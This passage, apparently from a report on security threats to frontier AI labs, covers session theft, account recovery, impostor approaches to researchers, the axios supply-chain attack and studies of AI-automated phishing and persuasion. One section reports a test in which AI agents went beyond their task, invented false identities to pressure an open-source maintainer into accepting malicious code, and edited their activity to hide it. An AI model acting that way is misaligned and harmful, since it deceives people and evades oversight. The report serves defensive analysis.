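Attackers can also steal a session after an employee has signed in with a passkey. The site gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the employee signed in. Anyone who copies the token can usually act as the employee until it expires. Mandiant found intruders collecting long-lived tokens, some from software suppliers with access to their customers' systems. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) reports that another group stole tokens by phoning executives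 and posing as the help desk. Shorter sessions limit the damage, and so does requiring a new passkey signature before a sensitive action. Some products also check whether a token has moved to a different device.

None of these measures helps much if the attacker controls the employee's computer. Malicious software there can act inside a session the employee has opened, so its activity comes from the expected device and address. A separate hardware key stops the software from copying the private key but not from misusing the open session. Some passkeys are easier to copy because they sync between devices through a cloud account. Anyone who takes over that account may get the passkeys too, much as Retool's attacker got the codes. For its highest level of assurance, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, therefore requires keys that cannot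 leave their hardware.

### Sound account recovery

Employees lose phones and security keys, so a lab needs a way to let them back into their accounts. An impostor only has to pass the same checks as a locked-out employee. NIST's SP 800-63-4 guidelines set separate rules for account recovery. They call for organisations to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of signing in, so that losing one does not lock them out. Someone who still has a passkey can then use it to register a replacement for what they lost, without a help-desk worker having to judge who is calling.

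Adding a credential to an account must be about as hard as signing in with it. NIST ranks sign-in methods in three assurance levels. Before adding a credential, a user must authenticate at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which they will use the new credential, whichever is lower. An attacker who has only a password should therefore not be able to add a passkey to an account that already has stronger protection. The organisation must also notify the user through a separate channel from the one used to make the change.

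In the case Bordjiba described, notifying the victims did little good because they thought they had made the change themselves. A lab could send a copy of each notification to its security team and block new credentials from accessing sensitive systems for a day.

For users who have lost everything, NIST recognises four methods of recovery:

| Method | How it works | How an attacker might abuse it |
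|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The user stores a long random code offline and can use it once | Persuade the user to type it into a false page |
| Issued code | The organisation sends a short-lived code to an address on file | Persuade the user to read it out, or take over the address |
| Recovery contact | The code goes to a trusted associate, who passes it on | Impersonate the user to the associate |
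| Repeated identity check | The user proves their identity again, for instance with official documents | Use forged documents or a deepfake |

NIST requires saved recovery codes to contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, while issued codes need only six digits, which gives a million. The difference matters little to an attacker who gets the code from the employee by phone instead of guessing it. NIST limits codes sent by text or voice to ten minutes and those sent by e-mail to 24 hours, but a caller who has just requested the code needs only a minute or two. A lab that expects skilled callers therefore needs to do more than follow the guidelines.

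NIST also allows an organisation to use its own method, such as a conversation with a support worker, provided that it analyses the risk and documents the decision. A call-back check is the obvious safeguard, but the number on file often belongs to the phone that the employee has lost, or that an impostor claims to have lost. The help desk can instead call the employee's manager on the manager's recorded number and ask the manager to confirm the loss with the employee through another route. This adds no protection if the manager only says that the caller sounds like the employee.

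Okta's strictest recommended arrangement avoids most of these conversations. Staff have physical security keys registered to them before they first sign in, and anyone adding or changing a credential must always verify themselves first with a method that resists phishing. The sign-in page then needs no "forgot password" link. In the rare cases that remain, an outside service can check a government identity document and confirm that a live person is presenting it. For an account that can grant access to model weights, a lab would be wiser to require an office visit, because deepfakes can fool remote face checks.

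### The cost for remote staff and contractors

Labs do not publish what account recovery costs them, but a rough estimate of the cost of hardware keys is possible. A lab that gives two keys to each of its 3,000 employees and contractors, at an assumed $50 per key, would spend $300,000. If people lose 5 per cent of the keys each year, the lab would spend another $15,000 a year, plus postage, to replace about 300 of them.

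The second key greatly reduces the number of risky recoveries. With one key each, 3,000 people would lock themselves out about 150 times a year. With two, a person is locked out only if the other key disappears before the replacement arrives. If replacement takes two weeks and the losses are independent, there would be about 300 × 0.05 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 lockouts a year across the lab. The real number would be higher, because some people will keep both keys in the same bag and lose them together. But even ten cases a year would be few enough to handle slowly and carefully, with two people approving each reset.

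The larger problems are delay and equipment. Employees near an office can prove their identity in person and collect a new key within hours, but someone working abroad may have to travel or wait for a courier, which can take several days. The lab also has to be sure who receives the parcel, which is hard if nobody there has met the person. Contractors often work on laptops that belong to another company, which the lab cannot check for malicious software. The lab can send them its own laptops, at perhaps $2,000 each (another $1 million for 500 contractors), or limit their accounts to systems where a stolen session would do little harm.

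Labs need to be especially careful with outsourced help desks because their staff change often and may serve several customers. Clorox's lawsuit suggests that a lab should not rely on an outside firm to follow a written procedure. The lab could let the outside desk answer questions and open requests but allow only its own employees to reset accounts, which would mean paying some of them to be available at night.

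Marks and Spencer accepted even more disruption after its attack. Norman told MPs that early in the rebuild, everyone working on the systems had to be inside a protected data centre, with no remote access, and that this slowed recovery. A lab could hardly run all its research that way, but it could apply the same restrictions to the few administrators who can restore or replace everyone else's credentials.

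## False identities used to approach AI researchers

Some attackers write to one person under a false name for days or weeks before asking for anything that could do harm, whereas the callers who took over staff accounts in 2026 usually needed their target to act within minutes.

### How a slow approach works

The attacker poses as someone the target would be pleased to hear from, such as a known expert, a journalist or the founder of a company in the same field. The first message might only propose a conversation or offer a place on a committee, and it often has no link or attachment for a mail filter to flag. If the target replies, the attacker learns that the pretext works and that the target is willing to talk. The attacker then sends a file to open or a page to sign in to, and the request seems natural because they are already in conversation.

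Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented the start of one such attack on Keir Giles, who studies Russia for the policy institute Chatham House. On 22 May 2025, "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department invited Giles to a consultation. Giles often receives such invitations. Citizen Lab found no evidence that Weber exists. The sender used a Gmail account but copied in four State Department addresses, presumably to suggest that colleagues were following the exchange, though anyone can copy in any address, real or invented.

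Researchers are unusually easy to approach under a false identity. Their papers often include their e-mail addresses, and conference programmes show where they will be and when. Much of their work also begins with a message from a stranger, such as a student, a reviewer or a possible collaborator. An unexpected message about their latest paper is more likely to flatter them than to alarm them, as a message about a secret payment should alarm an accountant.

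Attackers have copied these academic habits. Cisco Talos, a security research team, found that hackers had used a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper as bait to spread SugarGh0st, a program that gives them control of an infected computer. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, an Iranian group routinely poses as journalists or scholars, and sometimes puts several invented people into one conversation. These invented people seem to vouch for each other, as the false lawyer did for the false chief executive in the alleged $129 million fraud.

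### The 2024 e-mails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint found SugarGh0st in e-mails to fewer than ten people, who all appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation. Proofpoint called the group responsible UNK_SweetSpecter in its *Security Brief*. The hackers wrote from a free e-mail account, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024).

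The organisation that Proofpoint did not name was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes an attack on the company's employees by the same group, with the same program and in the same month as the one Proofpoint reported. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file of supposed problems. Anyone who opened it would have seen a plausible list of ChatGPT error messages while SugarGh0st was being installed. The group skipped the harmless first exchange, perhaps because a customer with a complaint would not need to introduce themselves first.

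OpenAI learned of the e-mails from an outside tip. It contacted the employees who seemed to have been targeted and found that its existing security controls had kept the messages out of their work accounts. The group had also written to personal accounts. OpenAI described the attempts as failures but did not explain what happened to the messages sent to those accounts. They are the more worrying part of the attack because a company's mail filter does not cover its employees' private e-mail.

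OpenAI described the group as a suspected China-based adversary. Proofpoint had evidence that the operators used Chinese, but it could not confidently connect the campaign to a particular state objective. Because the group targeted so few people at one AI company, it was probably interested in that company's technology.

The group also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found accounts that had asked for topics that would interest government employees and for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that the group had got nothing from its models that was unavailable elsewhere, though models in 2024 were much weaker than today's.

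### TA419 and the policy experts

The best-documented campaigns since then have targeted people who study or advise on policy. In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 impersonated the US-China Business Council and John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on competition with China. The group wrote to specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations.

Proofpoint first described another group, TA419, on 1 October 2026. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that TA419 had been trying to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. In February 2026, it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. In the subject line, it asked for feedback on the "Military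 Integration of Claude", a topic of public debate at the time, according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026).

From 8 July the group used the names of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science and technology office, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who had worked at the State Department. It sent messages inviting people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist, or to help with a Senate committee's report on export controls for AI.

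People who replied received a link to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service. When they tried to open a document, a fake browser window drawn inside the page asked them to sign in. Checking the window's web address would not have helped, because the address was part of the drawing. The window was used for a relay attack designed to capture the resulting session, but a passkey would have stopped the sign-in.

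TA419's known targets were policy experts, not lab staff. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint did not name the targets but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. It inferred "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The word "alone" leaves open the possibility that the group also wanted technology, but some press accounts omitted the word, including *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

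Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group "China-aligned". The company based this label on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fits the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The targets are therefore evidence of both who the hackers are and what they want, so the two conclusions are not independent. The malware and infrastructure are better evidence of who they are. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

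One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre on technology and democracy. Engler told Reuters that the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off", and discovered the deception by asking others in the field. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that specialists had found no confirmed break-in or data leak, though a second-hand report is weak evidence that nobody gave up a password.

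Attacks on policy experts still matter to labs because some of these experts correspond with lab employees, and anyone who takes over an expert's mailbox can read those conversations and continue them. The employee would see the expert's real address and the earlier messages, and any reply would go to the attacker. There is no public evidence that TA419 has done this. Labs could also help outsiders who are approached by attackers posing as lab staff, by publishing a contact point that confirms whether a message really came from an employee.

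### False meetings and false recruiters

Attackers have already reached a frontier lab by deceiving a programmer who did not work there. The programmer, Jason Saayman, is the lead maintainer of axios, a free software package that other programs use to exchange data over the web. It has nearly 100 million downloads a week. Google attributed the attack on axios to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

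*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces an account by Saayman, a software maintainer. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels where people shared the company's posts. It also had profiles of the company's team and of other software maintainers, which Saayman presumes were fake.

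The impostors then arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting that a group of people seemed to be attending. Saayman saw a message that something on the system was out of date and installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Teams. The installation gave the attackers control of Saayman's computer and the credentials for publishing axios.

The attackers published the first poisoned version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted using the stolen account. Another contributor then alerted the community and contacted npm, the service that distributes the package. npm removed the poisoned versions at 03:15. At its average rate, axios would have had about 1.7 million downloads in those three hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

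One of the downloads was at OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that an automated process for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the poisoned version. The process had access to the certificate that shows an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the harmful code ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its intellectual property.

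The attackers deceived nobody at OpenAI and may not have had the company in mind. The Hacker News quotes a security researcher who said the group had historically targeted cryptocurrency founders, investors and public figures. But the case shows that a lab can be exposed through people it has never employed and may never have heard of.

At least six other well-known maintainers reported that impostors had approached them in a similar way without success. Jean Burellier received a LinkedIn message from a supposed company representative, followed by Slack invitations and a fake Teams call. When Burellier declined to install an update and suggested rescheduling, the impostors deleted the conversations. Pelle Wessman accepted an invitation to record a podcast, but refused to install an application when the recording site showed an error. The impostors then asked Wessman to run a command, and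 disappeared when Wessman refused again.

Both programmers could protect themselves by refusing to run a stranger's software, which is much easier than working out whether the company or the podcast was real. One success against six failures is weak evidence of how often the method works, because people who have been fooled may not know it or may keep quiet.

False recruiters use much the same method. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks described Contagious Interview, a campaign it linked to North Korea, in which supposed employers got programmers to run malware during job interviews. An interview is a good pretext because programmers expect a coding exercise, and employees who are looking for another job will rarely mention it to their current employer's security team. Real recruiters contact AI researchers so often that a false one would hardly stand out. There appears to be no public case of a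 false recruiter deceiving a frontier lab's employee, but such a case would be unusually likely to go unreported.

### Whether training helps

Companies commonly respond to phishing by training their staff, but the largest recent trial found that this achieves little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They found no significant relationship between recently completing the annual security course and falling for the messages.

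The researchers also tested embedded training, which shows employees a lesson immediately after they fall for a simulated message. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that this lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 per cent. If that means percentage points, the more generous reading, there were 17 fewer failures per 1,000 messages. HR Dive reports that about 75 per cent of employees spent a minute or less on the lessons, and that a third closed the page without engaging with the material.

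Some employees were much easier to fool than others. According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56 per cent clicked at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice and nearly 10 per cent failed at least three times. If every employee had received all ten messages and had the same chance of failing each time, that chance would have been about 8 per cent, and only about 18 per cent of employees would have failed at least twice and about 4 per cent at least three times. A lab might therefore gain more by giving extra technical protection to the people who fail repeatedly than by sending everyone on another course.

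An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resilient to phishing and could make them more susceptible. Warnings attached to suspicious e-mails did work well.

Other studies have found that training helps. Gamisch (2023), in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, reported significant improvement at one small or medium-sized firm, where pleasant campaigns seemed to work better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff. Of the people taught to pause and think about a message, 7.5 per cent responded to a phishing e-mail, compared with 13.4 per cent of those taught rules for spotting one. The idea is promising, but if the participants were divided equally between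 these two groups and an untrained one, the difference is only about seven people.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers behind the UC San Diego trial, told SC Media that many earlier studies trained students in a laboratory and then tested them again. People in such a test pay more attention than hospital staff with a full inbox. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) adds that in some recent studies that found an improvement, most participants had not read the training material. They may have improved because being caught reminded them to be careful, not because of what the lesson taught.

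The large trials deserve more weight because they tested ordinary employees at work. But they used single messages that asked for something unsafe, so they didn't test slow approaches, which start without an unsafe request. Nobody seems to have tested whether training helps people who have been corresponding with an impostor for two weeks. Technical expertise is not enough protection either, since Saayman had plenty of it.

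### Reporting and isolation

A lab can also encourage staff to report suspicious messages so that it can learn of attacks quickly. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly with a manageable amount of work, and that employees kept reporting over long periods.

Suppose an attacker writes to several employees, each of whom falls for the message with probability *f*, reports it with probability *r*, or ignores it. If people who report the message act as quickly as people who fall for it, the probability that the first person to act reports it is *r* / (*r* + *f*). With *f* at 8 per cent, as estimated from the hospital trial, and *r* at an assumed 20 per cent, the probability is 71 per cent. Training that reduced *f* by 1.7 percentage points would raise it to 76 per cent, while doubling *r* would raise it to 83 per cent.

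Those figures assume that the security team warns everyone at once, which is optimistic. An attacker who approaches slowly gives the team more time, because an employee can report the harmless first message days before anyone receives a dangerous one. The employee would need to know that an unexpected invitation is worth reporting, and that nobody will complain if it turns out to be genuine.

Employee reporting is less likely to expose an impostor who contacts very few people. If an impostor writes to nine employees and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 13 per cent chance that nobody does. If the impostor writes to only one, that chance is 80 per cent. An employee who is secretly talking to a recruiter is even less likely to report the contact. A lab could offer a confidential contact outside the employee's team who would check the recruiter's identity without telling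 a manager.

Technical isolation limits what attackers can reach even when the target is completely convinced. A lab can have staff open strangers' documents on a temporary remote machine that stores no logins, and join outside video calls from a separate laptop. If Saayman had joined the false meeting from such a laptop, the attackers would have gained control of a computer that did not hold the credentials they needed. At an assumed $2,000 each, spare laptops for 1,000 researchers would cost $2 million, which is little for a frontier lab. Inconvenience is a bigger obstacle, because a researcher who wants to run a collaborator's code on the lab's data will be tempted to move the code to their main machine.

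Isolation also does not stop an employee from explaining an unpublished method to a friendly correspondent. To prevent this, a lab depends on employees checking who their correspondents are, as Engler did, and on clear rules about what staff may discuss with outsiders.

A lab can isolate itself from a new version of a software package by waiting to install it. OpenAI traced its exposure to a misconfigured process that did not fix the exact version of a component and set no minimum age for new packages. npm removed the poisoned axios release within three hours, so a minimum age of one day would have kept it out, even though nobody at OpenAI could have known that someone had deceived Saayman.

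## AI systems that carry out the deception

A team working by hand can target only a few people at a time with a deception as elaborate as the one that fooled Jason Saayman. AI systems can now do parts of the work: researching the target, writing the messages, answering replies, speaking on the phone and keeping several false identities going at once. Researchers have tested all of these to some extent, but apparently no published test has targeted frontier lab staff.

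### Researching a target and writing the message

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed a phishing e-mail without human help. They tested it in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, who expected marketing e-mails. They randomly assigned these people to four groups. One group received an ordinary phishing e-mail, one received an e-mail written by human experts, one received e-mails the tool produced on its own, and one received e-mails from the tool after a person had checked its work and corrected it where necessary.

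Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. They started with nothing but e-mail addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Open-weight models on the researchers' own computers wrote personalised e-mails to 3,310 of these people, at about 3 cents each. A senior researcher wrote by hand to another 100, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic message. The two experiments produced these click rates:

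| Type of e-mail | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, checked by a human | 56% | Not tested |
| Personalised by a human | 54% | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and human experts in 2024 is weak evidence. With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35 to 73 per cent. The experts also sent a single e-mail about research posts to their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates, so it describes 2024 models despite its later date.

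In the German experiment, the human clearly outperformed the AI with the same information. Even allowing for the small number of handwritten e-mails, the human's true success rate was probably at least 16 per cent. But the researchers were imitating an attacker of moderate means, so they used modest models and little tuning. Today's best models write far better, so the AI's 10 per cent is more likely a lower bound than an upper bound. No published field trial appears to show how much higher the rate is now.

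The saving in labour is much less doubtful. The 2024 tool produced an accurate and useful profile for 88 per cent of its targets and researched the wrong person for 4 per cent. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people, whereas the tool did it for roughly four cents.

In the German university's study, employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3 per cent of the AI's personalised e-mails, about half the rate of the others. They may be more careful, but Czybik and colleagues also found that the models kept less of the original wording when they had more material to summarise. A stronger model might keep the useful details, so AI researchers, who tend to have long public records, may not be safer from such e-mails. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, recommends making personal information harder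 to link to e-mail addresses, which is difficult for people who publish papers.

More detail also makes a phishing e-mail more persuasive only when it is accurate and fits the recipient. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 US workers judge AI-written phishing e-mails containing up to four levels of detail about their own jobs, from the employer's name to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised participants' odds of intending to click by 28 per cent. Over the three steps from lowest to highest, the odds roughly double (1.28³ ≈ 2.1), which would turn a 10 per cent chance into about 19 per cent. Wrong or ill-fitting details made people suspicious. The participants knew that every message was fake, so the comparison between levels is more useful than the rates.

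As the messages became more personal, participants who did not intend to click also became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. For a lab that relies on staff reports, this may be worse than the extra clicks.

The pretext of a phishing e-mail can matter more than who writes it. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study at a large university, 40 of 227 people clicked on an AI-written e-mail about something timely, compared with one of 216 for an AI-written version of a common phishing message.

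### Holding a conversation

In a slow social engineering attack, someone has to answer the target's questions and overcome their doubts, while a phishing e-mail needs only one click. The best evidence on how well AI does this comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again.

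The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, several of them world champions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This experiment measured an action, though a small donation is very different from handing over a login.

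The AI's advantage over humans came largely from writing faster and longer replies. The AI sent 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it.

An AI system posing as a colleague in a chat would have to accept similar limits, because a person cannot type 294 words in a second. These limits would remove much of its advantage over experts, but the slowed-down AI was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. By e-mail, an AI system could write at length after a plausible delay. An attacker who could not hire a champion debater can now use similar skill in hundreds of conversations at once. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether a partner had made things up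 was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

These were conversations between strangers about politics, and the participants lost nothing by being persuaded. An engineer asked to share an unpublished method has a professional reason to refuse. It is also uncertain whether researching the target helps in this kind of conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which AI messages were significantly more persuasive when tailored to the reader's psychology, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

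Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would matter little to an attacker who needs a password today, but it hinders one who hopes to change how a lab's staff think about safety or release decisions.

Such an attacker might instead tamper with an AI assistant that staff already use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a barely detectable amount, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36.

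Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never received the argument, because the subject did not come up. That explains only part of the weak result. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be just 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations in that group. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained discussion. The finding is reassuring about hidden bias in an assistant, but an impostor can raise the subject in the first message.

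### Speaking on the phone

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to speech software so that it could make phone calls on its own. The system called 240 volunteers who played employees of an invented company and held both sensitive and harmless information. Of these, 52 per cent disclosed something sensitive. The rate was 77 per cent among people given no warning and 33 per cent among those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

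The volunteers had nothing to lose by talking, so they were probably more forthcoming than real employees would be. The warnings seem to have worked much better than the phishing courses at UC San Diego Health, but the volunteers had read them just before the call, whereas a lab's employees might have taken their course months earlier.

A larger and more recent study used better voices but no live conversation. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a call. Overall, 16.5 per cent would comply with the scams or were unsure. Counting the unsure may overstate the attacker's success. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study, the rate reached 36.1 per cent when the caller used a cloned voice to pose as the listener's sister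 in distress. The summary also reports that how persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded.

Familiarity with AI did not help people identify AI voices. Frequent users identified them 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for people who never used AI.

The study's economic estimates for scams on the general public show why automation appeals to ordinary criminals. A human caller on US wages would lose an expected $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Those three would still need 226 to 655 days of uninterrupted calling to repay the cost of building the system. BlackFile, which phoned companies' employees in 2026, could afford to hire human callers because a single victim might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars.

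Neither experiment tested whether an AI caller could fool a real employee in a live call about real work. A caller with a convincing voice also has to respond promptly, and the AI agents in Barrington and colleagues' video calls did not.

### Managing several false identities

In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people to deceive someone, although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes the incident, which happened during a test of whether AI agents could solve challenges on a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in total.

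Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, directly to people.

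AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic and found no evidence of real-world harm. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that both companies responded by calling for stronger shared practices for testing AI agents.

The incident is good evidence that one system can combine the research, the writing and the false identities, but poor evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with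 real people.

The agent's social engineering failed against a human reviewer doing a normal job, though AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases. This matters particularly to labs because they run powerful agents on their own systems, often before anyone else can. An agent that needs a permission to finish a task might try to deceive the employee who can grant it. This incident provides no evidence of an agent doing so, but a lab can reasonably require staff to verify an unusual request from an internal agent as they would one from a stranger.

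### AI in real espionage

Companies that provide AI models can sometimes see how attackers use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operator that used Claude throughout its operations. AI collected public information to build lists of targets, set up the websites and servers for phishing, sent the e-mails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the automated routines.

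Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The operator copied e-mail records from at least eight organisations in one campaign. It also exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete, unpublished software kit for a drone's vision system. Anthropic did not list AI labs among this group's types of target, but the drone software is much like a lab's research secrets.

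The case shows that a capable espionage group trusts AI with most steps of a phishing campaign. It does not show that the AI made people easier to fool, because nobody knows how many e-mails the group sent or how well it would have done without Claude. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and can see only misuse of its own models. The operator used weaker Claude models than Mythos 5 or Fable, so it evidently did not need access to the strongest models.

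### Cheaper attempts and more convincing ones

So far, automation has lowered the cost of an attempt far more clearly than it has raised the chance of success. Researching and writing to all 3,000 people at a large lab by hand, at 34 minutes each, would take 1,700 hours, or $85,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. The 2024 tool could have done it for about $120. This saving matters far more to a criminal who will accept any victim than to a state that wants a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars and can easily afford $85,000. Automation also saves less when an attacker has few targets, and TA419, which posed as an Anthropic employee, targeted fewer than ten people.

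Sending more messages to one lab may not help the attacker if the first report lets the security team warn everyone. The chance that somebody clicks before anyone reports then depends on the click and reporting rates, not on the number of messages. If 20 per cent of recipients report, that chance would be about 17 per cent for generic messages, 33 per cent for AI-personalised ones and 55 per cent for the human's, based on the German university's click rates. A more convincing message raises the chance by getting more clicks, and raises it further if it also makes people less likely to report it.

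Low-cost phishing becomes more dangerous when AI gives every target a different sender and story, because one report then does not expose the other attempts. If 10 per cent of people click and 40 per cent of those enter their password, about the proportion in the *Lateral Phishing* study, each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of getting a password. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. Passkeys would reduce this risk far more than better training would.

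Automating deception also lets attackers target more people outside the lab. A skilled operator is unlikely to spend two weeks befriending every contractor, co-author and software maintainer connected to a lab, but AI agents could try. Many of these people have no security team to warn them. For a few well-defended labs, this wider targeting probably matters more than an increase in messages to their own staff.

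Labs can also use AI to screen messages. In early tests by Heiding and colleagues in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing e-mails and none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine e-mails are far too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of genuine e-mails would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. At a lab whose staff receive 100,000 genuine e-mails a day, such a filter would wrongly flag 15,000 of them.

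## False applicants and recruited employees

Passkeys and call-back checks keep out people who pretend to be employees, but they don't stop someone hired under a false name or a genuine employee who has agreed to work for an outsider, because the lab gave both of them valid logins. Few cases involving frontier AI developers are public. Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and a former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial for allegedly recording meetings.

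### How North Korean workers get hired

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean programmers who take remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for a government under sanctions. US prosecutors have repeatedly described much the same method. The worker applies under the identity of a real American, which may be stolen or rented, so the employer's background check finds a real person with no criminal record. The employer mails a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running alongside many others, and the worker controls it from abroad. Prosecutors call this arrangement a laptop farm. In the company's software, the activity looks like that of an employee working from home on the assigned laptop.

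Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from a house in Arizona. According to the Justice Department, the farm helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies in the names of 68 Americans, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, which looks more like wages than the proceeds of theft. A judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

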